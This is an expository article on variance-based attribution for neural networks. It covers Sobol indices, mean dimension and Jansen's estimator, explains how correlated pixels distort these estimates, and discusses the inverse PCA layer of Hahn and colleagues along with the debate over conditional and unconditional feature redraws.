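# Variance-Based Attribution with Dependent Inputs, and the Inverse PCA Layer

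## What does variance-based attribution measure?

Variance-based attribution explains a mathematical model by dividing the variance of its output among its inputs. The more an input's variation changes the output, the larger its share. The method was developed outside machine learning, in the study of computer simulations, where it is called global sensitivity analysis. In the lecture slides *Sobol’ Indices*, Owen (2016) lists typical cases, such as the lift and drag of a plane's wing, climate projections, and the predicted effects of a malaria eradication strategy. In each case, the analyst has code that computes an answer from the inputs, often slowly, but usually has no formula. Users of a trained neural network are in a similar position. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can tell which inputs drive the result by looking at millions of neurons.

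The theory behind variance-based attribution assumes that the inputs are statistically independent, but the pixels of an image are not, since a pixel usually resembles its neighbours. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) proposes a fix for image classifiers. It adds a linear layer, called the inverse PCA layer, in front of a trained network, so that the analysis can vary uncorrelated combinations of pixels instead of individual pixels. To judge this fix, we first need to know what the analysis measures when the inputs are independent.

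### The variance of an output over a dataset

A trained network is a fixed function g of d inputs, x₁, …, x_d. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. A classifier returns one score per class, so the analyst picks one, say the score for the digit 7, and lets g be that score. Running g on every image in a dataset gives a list of scores. Their variance, σ², is the average squared distance from their mean. The network adds no randomness, so all of σ² comes from differences between the images.

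The result therefore depends on both the data and the network. If one corner pixel is black in every image, it contributes nothing to the variance, even if making it white would change the network's output a lot.

The analysis therefore describes a model's behavior over a whole dataset and doesn't explain any single prediction. Hahn and colleagues distinguish variance-based methods from those that explain individual predictions, such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and Layerwise Relevance Propagation, which passes one prediction's score back through the network. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) makes the same distinction for simulations, where a partial derivative at one point measures local sensitivity and global indices are used to study the model over the whole range of its inputs.

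The two can disagree badly. Take the small function

g = x₁ + x₁x₂.

When both inputs are zero, the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, so a local method assigns x₂ no influence at that point. Over a population of points, however, x₂ contributes to half of the variance, as calculated below.

### Independence, covariance and correlation

Two random quantities are independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Covariance is a cruder measure of dependence. For two quantities X and Y, it is the average of (X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y). It is positive when X and Y tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Quantities with zero covariance are called uncorrelated.

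Independent quantities with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². X completely determines Y, but their covariance is zero because X and XY = X³ both have mean 0. Covariance measures only the linear part of a relationship, and this parabola has no linear part. This matters for the inverse PCA layer because its inputs, the principal components of the data, are uncorrelated by construction but may still depend on one another.

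The variance of a sum X + Y is the variance of X, plus the variance of Y, plus twice their covariance. When the covariance is zero, the total is just the sum of the two variances. Variance-based attribution writes a complicated function as a sum of uncorrelated pieces, whose variances add up to the variance of the output. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, state that these variances are shares of the output variance only when the inputs are independent.

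### Splitting a function into uncorrelated pieces

The rewriting is a form of ANOVA (analysis of variance), which began in agriculture. Owen introduces it with an example modelled on a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie, using made-up yields for four potato varieties and three fertilizers.

| Yield (kg) | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 | 110.0 |
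| Fertilizer 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 | 116.6 |
| Fertilizer 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 | 142.4 |
| Mean | 121.9 | 128.4 | 105.4 | 136.3 | 123.0 |

The overall mean is 123.0. Plots with fertilizer 3 yield 19.4 more than that on average, and plots with variety 3 yield 17.6 less. These differences are main effects. If there were only main effects, variety 3 under fertilizer 3 would yield 123.0 + 19.4 − 17.6 = 124.8. Its yield in the table is 111.9, which is 12.9 lower. The gap is due to an interaction, in which variety 3 gains much less from the fertilizer than varieties 1 and 2 do.

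If we pick one of the twelve cells at random, the variance of the yield is 405.4. The fertilizer effects have a variance of 195.4 (48 per cent of the total), the variety effects 129.3 (32 per cent) and the interactions 80.7 (20 per cent). These add up exactly to the total because every fertilizer appears with every variety equally often, which makes the two factors independent.

The functional ANOVA does the same for a function of d independent inputs. Write E for an average over the distribution of the inputs, and a vertical bar for "given". The construction starts with the overall mean and works upwards:

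- the constant is g₀ = E[g];
- the term for input i is gᵢ = E[g | xᵢ] − g₀;
- the term for a pair is gᵢⱼ = E[g | xᵢ, xⱼ] − gᵢ − gⱼ − g₀.

In general, the term gᵤ for a set u of inputs is the average of g given the inputs in u, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of u. Each term is the part of g due to its inputs jointly and not to any smaller subset of them. There are 2^d terms, one for each subset of the d inputs, including a constant for the empty set, and they add up to g.

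The expansion is useful because its different terms are uncorrelated. Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs when the others are held fixed, which Owen proves by induction on the size of the term's input set. If u and v are two different sets, at least one input xⱼ belongs to only one of them, say u. Averaging the product gᵤgᵥ over xⱼ first gives zero, because gᵥ does not depend on xⱼ and gᵤ averages to zero. This step requires independent inputs, since xⱼ varies while the others stay fixed.

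With the covariances gone, the variances add:

σ² = the sum of σ²ᵤ over all non-empty sets u,

where σ²ᵤ, the variance component of u, is the variance of gᵤ. Dividing a component by σ² gives the Sobol index of u. Sobol indices are never negative and sum to one. The name has more than one use in the literature: *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023), for instance, gives it to certain sums of components, while Sobol′ himself and Hahn and colleagues attach it to the single ratio. Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, adds that the terms themselves are uncorrelated but need not be independent, which the example below illustrates.

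Several people found this expansion while working on different problems. Hoeffding found it while studying U-statistics, which average a function over all small groups of observations in a sample, and published it in 1948 in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Sobol′ reached it in 1969 through work on numerical integration. Owen describes Hoeffding's approach as analysis, because it breaks the function into pieces, and Sobol′'s as synthesis, because he expanded the function in a basis of simple step-shaped functions and then grouped the terms that involved the same inputs.

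### A worked example

In the earlier example, g = x₁ + x₁x₂, let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The overall mean of g is 0. Given x₁, the average of g is x₁ because x₂ has mean 0, so the term for x₁ is x₁. Given x₂, the average of g = x₁(1 + x₂) is 0 because x₁ has mean 0, so the term for x₂ is 0. The remainder, x₁x₂, is the interaction term.

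The variance components are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂, and E[x₁²]·E[x₂²] = 1 for the pair. The variance of g is their sum, 2, so the Sobol indices are ½, 0 and ½. The terms x₁ and x₁x₂ are uncorrelated but dependent, because a large value of x₁ makes a large product more likely.

What should one say about the importance of x₂? There are two standard answers. The first-order index of an input is its own component, σ²ᵢ = Var(E[g | xᵢ]), the expected fall in the output's variance once the analyst learns xᵢ. For x₂ it is 0. The total index is

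τ²ᵢ = E[Var(g | all inputs but i)],

the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. With independent inputs it equals the sum of all components whose sets contain i. Jansen calls the first quantity the main-effect variance and the second the all-effects variance, which are perhaps the better names.

In the example, holding x₂ fixed leaves g = x₁(1 + x₂) with variance (1 + x₂)², whose average is 2. Holding x₁ fixed leaves a variance of x₁², whose average is 1. So the total indices are 2 and 1, in agreement with the sums of components, 1 + 1 and 0 + 1. (The preprint by Hahn and colleagues misprints the total index as Var(E[g | all inputs but i]). That is the variance the other inputs explain between them, and for x₁ here it would be 0 instead of 2. Their description in words is correct.)

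A ranking by first-order indices alone would have placed x₂ last, as an input with no effect. Sobol′ warns about this with a chemical example in which the amounts of two elements may each matter little, while compounds that contain both matter a great deal. Total indices detect such inputs. Sobol′ credits their introduction to his own earlier work and to a 1996 paper by Homma and Saltelli.

Analysts can also use total indices to decide which inputs to hold fixed. If an input's total index is zero, the output does not depend on that input at all. If the index is small, the analyst can fix the input at some value with little error, and Sobol′ derived bounds on that error. Suppose a group of inputs has a total index of 1 per cent of the variance. Fixing them causes a mean squared error of at least 1 per cent of the variance, whatever values the analyst chooses. If the analyst chooses the values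 at random, the error is below 3 per cent of the variance at least half the time.

The two total indices in the example add up to 3, although the variance is only 2, because both include the interaction. They are therefore not shares of the variance, but the excess of 1 is the variance due to the interaction.

### Mean dimension

Since the Sobol indices are non-negative and sum to one, they can serve as probabilities. Imagine drawing a set of inputs at random, each set u with a probability equal to its Sobol index. The mean dimension of g is the expected number of inputs in the set drawn:

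mean dimension = the sum of |u|·σ²ᵤ / σ² over all non-empty u,

where |u| is the number of inputs in u. In the example, the draw gives a set of one input half the time and a set of two otherwise, so the mean dimension is 1.5. For the potato table it is about 1.2.

Every set in the draw has at least one member and at most d, so the mean dimension lies between 1 and d. It equals 1 when the function is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one input each. It equals d when the function consists only of the interaction of all d inputs, as in the product of d independent inputs with mean zero. The mean dimension measures only how much the inputs interact, so a function can be complicated in other ways and still have a mean dimension of 1, such as the sum of a rapidly oscillating function of x₁ and another of x₂.

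The idea goes back to a paper on numerical integration, *The Dimension Distribution and Quadrature Test Functions* (Owen, 2003). Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an integral from very evenly spread points, had done surprisingly well on some problems with many variables. Owen showed numerically that the function in one such problem, which has 25 variables, is very nearly a sum of functions of at most three variables each, which explains the success. *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions* (Liu and Owen, 2006) then gave new identities for the mean dimension.

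A mean dimension close to 1 implies that a neural network's output is close to a sum of separate contributions from single inputs. A high mean dimension implies that the effect of an input depends heavily on the values of many others. According to a bound in Owen's slides, if the mean dimension is 1 + ε, interactions of k inputs account for at most ε/(k − 1) of the variance. At a mean dimension of 1.5, for example, interactions of eleven inputs account for at most 5 per cent of the variance, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

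Computing the mean dimension from its definition is hopeless for anything the size of an image. With 784 pixels there are 2^784 − 1 components, a number with 237 digits. Fortunately nobody needs them one by one. Add up the total indices of all d inputs. The component of a set u appears in the total index of each of its members, so it enters the sum exactly |u| times. Hence

the sum of τ²ᵢ over all inputs = the sum of |u|·σ²ᵤ over all sets,

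and dividing by σ² gives the mean dimension. In the example, (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The calculation needs d total indices and one variance: 785 numbers for the image. Owen's slides report such an estimate for a test function with 500 inputs, and its mean dimension came out at about 1.005, so the function is almost perfectly additive.

### Estimating total indices by redrawing one input

There remains the matter of estimating a total index without knowing any of the components inside it. The standard tool is Jansen's estimator. Take a random point x and compute g(x). Then replace xᵢ with a fresh, independent draw from the same distribution, keep everything else, and compute g again at the new point x′. The total index is half the mean squared change:

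τ²ᵢ = ½ E[(g(x′) − g(x))²].

The proof starts by fixing all inputs except the i-th. The outputs g(x) and g(x′) are then independent draws from the distribution of g given those values. The mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance, because their means cancel and their variances add. So half the mean squared change equals Var(g | all inputs but i), and averaging this over the fixed values gives the total index. The expansion also explains the result, because terms without xᵢ are equal at both points and cancel in the difference, leaving exactly the terms that the total index counts.

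In the example, redrawing x₁ changes g by (x₁′ − x₁)(1 + x₂). Each factor has a mean square of 2, so half the product of their mean squares is 2. Redrawing x₂ changes g by x₁(x₂′ − x₂), which has a mean square of 1 · 2, and half of that is 1. Both values match the total indices found above.

The formula is usually named after Jansen, though Sobol′ traces it to a 1994 paper by Jansen, Rossing and Daamen and to a 1982 paper by Šaltenis and Dzemyda. The estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. If an input has no effect, every difference is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero. Sobol′ also proved that the estimator's variance never exceeds that of the older estimator, which multiplies the two outputs instead of subtracting them.

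If a dataset is available, the fresh value can come from it. Hahn and colleagues take an image, replace one pixel with the same pixel from another randomly chosen image, and record how much the output changes. This replacement is called a swap. For N starting images with d pixels each, the procedure runs the network N times on the originals and N more times for each pixel, or N(d + 1) times in total. A thousand images of 784 pixels would need 785,000 runs, which takes little compute for a small network. The procedure doesn't require retraining the network or access to its internals.

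Hahn and colleagues first tried swaps on a problem with a known answer, the Ishigami function, a common test case in sensitivity analysis:

sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁.

Only x₁ and x₃ interact, and with all three inputs uniform between −π and π, the exact mean dimension is 1.24. Small networks trained to imitate the function from 48,000 sample points had an estimated mean dimension of 1.241, averaged over 20 repetitions. This is the favourable case because the three inputs were generated independently, so every swapped point could have appeared in the dataset.

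## Why does the decomposition need independent inputs?

Hahn and colleagues could generate the three inputs of the Ishigami function separately, but we can't generate the pixels of a photograph this way because they depend on one another. Finding the steps in the derivation that rely on independence shows what goes wrong when inputs are dependent. Some of the results hold even without independence.

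### Where independence enters

The terms add up to g under any joint distribution of the inputs, because the last term is defined as g minus all the others.

Independence first matters in the next step, where a term has to average to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. With two inputs, the terms are g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂) and g₁₂(x₁, x₂). Fix x₁ and average the interaction term over x₂:

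E[g₁₂ | x₁] = E[g | x₁] − g₁ − E[g₂ | x₁] − g₀ = −E[g₂ | x₁],

because E[g | x₁] is g₀ + g₁. If the inputs are independent, x₁ says nothing about x₂, so E[g₂ | x₁] is the overall mean of g₂, which is zero. If they are dependent, x₁ helps to predict g₂, and the interaction term contains that prediction with a minus sign.

The second use is in showing that the terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. For terms with mean zero, this is the same as being uncorrelated. For the two single-input terms,

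E[g₁g₂] = ∫∫ g₁(x₁) g₂(x₂) p(x₁, x₂) dx₁ dx₂,

where p is the joint density. Independence means that p(x₁, x₂) = p₁(x₁) p₂(x₂). The double integral then splits into the mean of g₁ times the mean of g₂, which is zero times zero. If p does not factor, the integral does not split, and in general it isn't zero. The interaction term is affected too: by the formula above, E[g₁g₁₂] = −E[g₁g₂], and the same holds for g₂.

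Uncorrelated inputs are not enough for this argument, because g₁ and g₂ can be nonlinear. In the earlier example with Y = X², X and Y are uncorrelated, but the two single-input terms of X² + Y are perfectly correlated.

### Covariances in the variance

Once the terms are correlated, the variance of their sum includes twice the covariance of every pair:

σ² = σ²₁ + σ²₂ + σ²₁₂ + 2Cov(g₁, g₂) + 2Cov(g₁, g₁₂) + 2Cov(g₂, g₁₂).

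Both covariances with g₁₂ equal −Cov(g₁, g₂), so the correction comes to −2Cov(g₁, g₂).

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, work through a simple case. Let g = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₁ now tells us something about x₂, whose average given x₁ is ρx₁. The term for x₁ is therefore (1 + ρ)x₁, the term for x₂ is (1 + ρ)x₂, and −ρ(x₁ + x₂) is left over as an "interaction", although g is a plain sum. With ρ = 0.5, the numbers are:

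| Set of inputs | Term | Variance of the term | Covariance with g, divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5x₁ | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 1.5x₂ | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.5(x₁ + x₂) | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ | 5.25 | 1 |

The parts add up to 2.25 more than the variance of g, which is 3. The covariance correction of −2.25 accounts for the difference.

The function x₁ + x₂ is already a sum of single-input terms, with no interaction, but the variances of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2, which is now less than the variance of the sum. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) point out in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* that the decomposition is unique only if the inputs are independent. Otherwise the analyst has to choose among several expansions, and the choice changes the attributions.

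The last column of the table shows one attempted repair, which credits each term with its covariance with g. These shares always sum to one, but Hart and Gremaud note that some can be negative, and a contribution of −0.5 to a variance is hard to interpret. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) constructs a different expansion for dependent inputs, but its variance formula still contains covariances.

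### What survives and what fails

The first-order and total indices do not depend on the expansion for their definitions. For any joint distribution,

σ² = Var(E[g | xᵢ]) + E[Var(g | xᵢ)],

and the same holds with "all inputs but i" in place of xᵢ. So the first-order index is still an expected fall in variance, and the total index τ²ᵢ is still the variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. Hart and Gremaud give τ²ᵢ another meaning that also survives. It is the smallest mean squared error that anyone can achieve when approximating g without using xᵢ.

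However, dependence changes what the two indices count. According to *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016), the first-order index includes an input's effect through its dependence on the others, while the total index leaves it out. In the example, each first-order index is 2.25 and each total index is 0.75, whereas with independent inputs an input's first-order index can never exceed its total index. The first-order indices sum to 4.5 and the total indices to 1.5, against a variance of 3. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns of both possibilities.

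The total index also no longer equals the sum of the variance components that involve its input. For x₁, those components are 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 3, but the total index is 0.75.

Dependence distorts the mean dimension most. Its definition requires probabilities, but here the variance components divided by σ² sum to 1.75, and the covariance shares include a negative number, so neither set can be used. The shortcut formula based on the total indices still gives (0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5, but an average interaction size cannot be below 1. For this function the formula gives 1 − ρ, which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1.

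### Two ways to redraw an input

Jansen's estimator also relies on independence. Its proof fixes all inputs except xᵢ, redraws xᵢ, and treats the outputs before and after as two draws from the same distribution. In the data, xᵢ follows its distribution given the other inputs, so the new value must come from that conditional distribution too. This happens automatically when the inputs are independent, because the conditional and marginal distributions are then the same, but with dependent inputs the analyst has to choose which one to draw from.

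Write x₋ᵢ for all inputs except the i-th, F for the joint distribution of the inputs and Fᵢ for the distribution of xᵢ on its own. Drawing the new value xᵢ′ given the other inputs yields the total index,

τ²ᵢ = ½ ∫∫ (g(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − g(x))² dF(xᵢ′ | x₋ᵢ) dF(x).

Drawing it without regard to them yields another quantity, which Hahn and colleagues call τ′:

τ′ᵢ = ½ ∫∫ (g(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − g(x))² dFᵢ(xᵢ′) dF(x).

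Swaps estimate τ′ because the analyst chooses the donor image at random, regardless of the rest of the starting image. Estimating τ² for a pixel would require the distribution of that pixel given the 783 others. A dataset will almost never contain two different images that agree on 783 pixels, so the analyst would need a model of what images look like. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, say that such conditional distributions are difficult to estimate from a limited sample.

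Their paper also shows how τ′ relates to τ². It studies permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much accuracy a model loses. For two of the three common versions, the limit with large samples is 2τ′. The reasoning is an extension of Jansen's proof. With the other inputs fixed, the outputs before and after the redraw are still independent draws, but they may come from different distributions. Their mean squared difference is then the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference of the two means. Averaging over the fixed inputs gives

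τ′ᵢ = ½ (τ²ᵢ + Vᵢ + Mᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the average variance of the output after the unrestricted redraw, and Mᵢ is the mean square of the shift in the average output that the redraw causes. With independent inputs, Vᵢ equals τ²ᵢ and Mᵢ is zero, so τ′ and τ² agree. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for Mᵢ. It grows with dependence, and interactions can amplify it.

If g has no interactions, however, τ′ᵢ is the variance of the part of g that contains xᵢ. For g = x₁ + x₂, τ′ᵢ is 1 for each input at any correlation, whereas τ² is 1 − ρ².

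### An input and its copy

The difference is clearest when one input duplicates another. Suppose a network computes g = x₁ and ignores x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁. Let x₁ be standard normal, so the output variance is 1.

| Index | x₁ (used) | x₂ (ignored copy) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | 1 |
| τ² | 0 | 0 |
| τ′ | 1 | 0 |

The first-order index gives each input full credit, since knowing either one determines the output. τ² is zero for both, including x₁, the only input the network uses. Once x₂ is known, x₁ cannot vary, so a conditional redraw returns the same value every time. An unrestricted redraw does change x₁, and half the mean squared change is 1. Redrawing x₂ in the same way does not change the output.

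The example also shows why an analyst can no longer discard every input with a small total index. Either input can be dropped, because the other contains the same information, but dropping both leaves nothing from which to predict g. Hart and Gremaud describe the same problem with two strongly dependent inputs, whose separate total indices are small while their joint index is large. Fixing an input at a constant is also risky. Setting x₁ to 0 here produces an error as large as the whole output variance, even though the total index of x₁ is zero.

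An index has what Hahn and colleagues call the zero-independence property if it is zero exactly when the output does not functionally depend on the input. τ² has this property when the inputs are independent but can lose it when they are dependent, as x₁ shows. τ′ keeps it even with dependent inputs, a result Hahn and colleagues credit to a then unpublished manuscript by Borgonovo, Cappelli, Plischke and Rudin. Because τ′ is an average of squares, it can be zero only if practically no swap changes the output, which means the output does not depend on the input anywhere that swaps can reach. Conversely, if the output does not depend on an input at all, every difference is zero, and so is τ′.

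The word "functionally" matters because a zero τ′ does not imply statistical independence. Hahn and colleagues say at one point that a zero τ′ means the output is independent of the input, but in the example τ′ for x₂ is zero even though the output always equals x₂.

Bénard and colleagues prove that τ² cannot wrongly reach zero if g is continuous and the inputs have a density bounded away from zero over their whole range, so an exact failure requires something like a perfect copy of an input. But τ² can be misleading even when it is above zero. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider a linear model with two correlated inputs and a third that is independent of them. If the model is x₁ + x₂ + 0.2x₃ and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, τ² is about 0.02 for each of them and 0.04 for x₃, so x₃ ranks first even though its coefficient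 is a fifth of theirs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have mostly argued about which draw is better in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory used to explain a single prediction. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Computing the expected output means averaging over the inputs not yet revealed, so the analyst must again choose whether to draw them given the revealed inputs or without regard to them.

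In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for unconditional draws. They use the copy example with inputs of 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and conditional Shapley values give each input ¼, so the ignored input receives half the credit. (τ² makes the opposite error and denies credit to the input that the network uses.) They argue causally that, however features are related in the world, a program's inputs cause its output, and anyone can set one input while leaving the others alone. Explaining the program means describing what happens when one input is set this way, which requires breaking the dependence between inputs.

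The case for conditional draws is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs may be irrelevant or arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management. Unconditional draws include points that never occur in the data, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large attributions. In the copy example, x₂ always equals x₁, so the function 11x₁ − 10x₂ gives the same output as x₁ on every data point. Yet its τ′ indices are 121 and 100, with an output variance of 1. Training on such data could not tell the two functions apart. A defender of τ′ can rightly reply that they are different programs and deserve different explanations, but the difference matters only if the program some day receives inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

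Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the dispute its slogan in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argued that the answer depends on the application. To support being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the unconditional ranking than with the conditional one. This is weak evidence because the result was almost guaranteed. In such a model, the unconditional Shapley value of a feature is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. Their underlying point is still sound, because an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs to know which features it uses.

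To illustrate the case for explaining the data rather than the model, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist studying the disease has little interest in which of several similar genes one model happened to keep. Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model never received, such as body mass index in a mortality model trained without it. They suggest this could help detect models that rely on stand-ins for a deliberately excluded sensitive feature.

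Bénard and colleagues make a similar distinction about τ² itself. They consider it suitable for finding the smallest set of inputs that still predicts well, since one of two near-copies is redundant, but not for finding every influential input.

Which pixels a trained classifier uses is a question about the model, so τ′ is the better index for it, provided the network's responses to swapped images are meaningful. Neither index works for the mean dimension when pixels are correlated. The τ² indices no longer add up to an average interaction size, and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate from swaps loses that meaning too.

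## How do correlated pixels distort the estimates?

Swapping single pixels causes two kinds of error when the pixels are correlated. The first is that the τ′ indices no longer add up to a count of interactions, even for a function we know exactly. The second arises because the network has to process images unlike any in its training data. Both errors tend to get worse as the correlation rises.

### How strongly pixels are correlated

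To measure pixel correlation, an analyst collects all pairs of pixels a given distance apart, computes the correlation across those pairs, and repeats this for other distances. *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure* (2021) describes an efficient way to do this and applies it to photographs of animals, flowers, foliage, snow and other subjects. Correlation is harder to measure at long distances because an image contains fewer pairs of pixels that far apart.

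Correlation is highest between adjacent pixels and falls with distance, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). It is about the same in every direction and hardly depends on where in the image the pixels are. How fast it falls depends on the photograph. *Natural images from the birthplace of the human eye* (2011) compares 23 images of one grass scrub scene, taken from different distances. The correlation reaches zero by a separation of 256 pixels, and it falls faster in those taken from farther away.

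Ruderman explained this pattern by the objects in a scene, in work that *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses. Let D(x) be the mean squared difference between two pixels a distance x apart. Two such pixels either belong to the same object or to different ones, so

D(x) = P_same(x)·D_same(x) + P_diff(x)·D_diff(x),

where each P is the probability of that case and each D the mean squared difference within it. Ruderman found that pixels within an object have a nearly uniform correlation, while pixels on different objects have none. The fall with distance therefore mostly reflects the shrinking chance that both pixels lie on the same object. This would also explain the faster fall in distant views, where each object covers fewer pixels.

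### Two pixels with a correlation of 0.95

Let x₁ and x₂ be two adjacent pixels, each standard normal, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. The simplest edge detector is their difference, g = x₁ − x₂, which is near zero in a smooth region and large where the brightness changes sharply. Since g has no interactions, its mean dimension ought to be 1.

The variance of g is 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ) = 0.1, which is small because the two pixels are usually almost equal and cancel. Replacing x₁ with a new value x₁′ changes the output by x₁′ − x₁, which has a mean square of 2, so τ′ is 1. It is also 1 for x₂, so the τ′ indices sum to 2. Dividing by the variance gives an estimated mean dimension of 2/0.1 = 20, although a function of two inputs cannot have a mean dimension above 2.

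For the sum x₁ + x₂, each swap changes the output by just as much, so the indices again sum to 2. But the variance is now 2(1 + ρ) = 3.9, because the pixels reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Dividing 2 by this variance gives an estimate of 1/(1 + ρ), or about 0.51, which is below the minimum possible value of 1.

Redrawing each pixel given the other does not remove the distortion. Each τ² is 1 − ρ² = 0.0975 for both functions, and dividing the total of 0.195 by each function's variance gives 1.95 for the difference and 0.05 for the sum. The 1.95 is perhaps the most misleading of these numbers, because it lies in the permitted range and an analyst could easily believe it.

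We can compare these results with a function that really does consist of an interaction, the product x₁x₂:

| | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 0.10 | 3.90 | 1.90 |
| Sum of τ′ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.81 |
| Estimate from swaps | 20 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Sum of τ² | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Estimate from conditional redraws | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With independent pixels, both estimates would be 1, 1 and 2. At a correlation of 0.95, swaps still give the product its 2, but they give the edge detector ten times as much. Conditional redraws also put the edge detector far above the product. Anyone comparing these functions by either estimate would conclude that the edge detector has the stronger interactions, when it has none. (In principal components, the difference and the sum each depend on a single input and get exactly 1.)

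### Any linear function

The same calculation works for any number of pixels. Let g = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, where the aᵢ are fixed weights and σᵢ² is the variance of pixel i. Swapping pixel i changes the output by aᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ), so τ′ᵢ = aᵢ²σᵢ². The estimate from swaps is therefore

Σᵢ aᵢ²σᵢ² / aᵀΣa,

where the Σ in the denominator is the covariance matrix of the pixels and aᵀΣa is the variance of g. Written out, that variance is the numerator plus aᵢaⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every ordered pair of different pixels. If these extra terms sum to zero, as they do for uncorrelated pixels, the estimate is 1, the right answer for a linear function.

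When pixels are positively correlated, weights of the same sign add to the variance and push the estimate below 1, so the estimates for blurring and averaging are too low. If the weights have opposite signs, the variance falls and the estimate rises. For example, a filter for thin lines with weights −1, 2 and −1 on three pixels in a row has an estimate of 30 if the correlation is 0.95 between neighbours and 0.90 between the outer two.

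Correlation distorts the estimates by different factors for different networks, so a simple correction won't work and comparisons between networks are unreliable. A network that relies on edges gets a higher estimate than one that relies on average brightness, whether or not either has any interactions. The distortion also depends on the dataset. For the edge detector, the estimate is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so it falls from 20 to 10 if ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.90, as it might in more distant views of the same scene.

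The individual τ′ indices of a linear function are still sensible, because they do not depend on the correlations. Problems arise when their sum is compared with a variance, which does depend on the correlations.

### Images unlike the training data

So far the functions have been known formulas, which hold for every input. Training constrains a network's output only on images like those in the training set, and swaps produce images unlike them.

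In the two-pixel example, x₁ has a mean of 0.95x₂ and a standard deviation of 0.31 given x₂. Swapped values don't depend on x₂, so about half of them lie more than three of these standard deviations from that mean, compared with about 3 in 1,000 of the original values. In a photograph, such a pixel would look like a speck in a smooth sky, and it would create an edge, which matters for a network that detects edges. A real pixel has several close neighbours, so a swapped value is probably even more out of place than this calculation implies.

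Hooker and Mentch (2019) give an everyday example in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. To measure the importance of pregnancy in a model that also takes gender as an input, the usual procedure evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch study permutation importance, which usually estimates 2τ′, so their findings also apply to swaps. Zhou coauthored a revised version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019).

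Hooker and Mentch's main experiment uses data simulated from a known formula. The output is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, with weights of 1 for x₁ to x₅, 0 for x₆, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x₇ to x₁₀. Each input is uniform between 0 and 1. All are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 data points, they fitted a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

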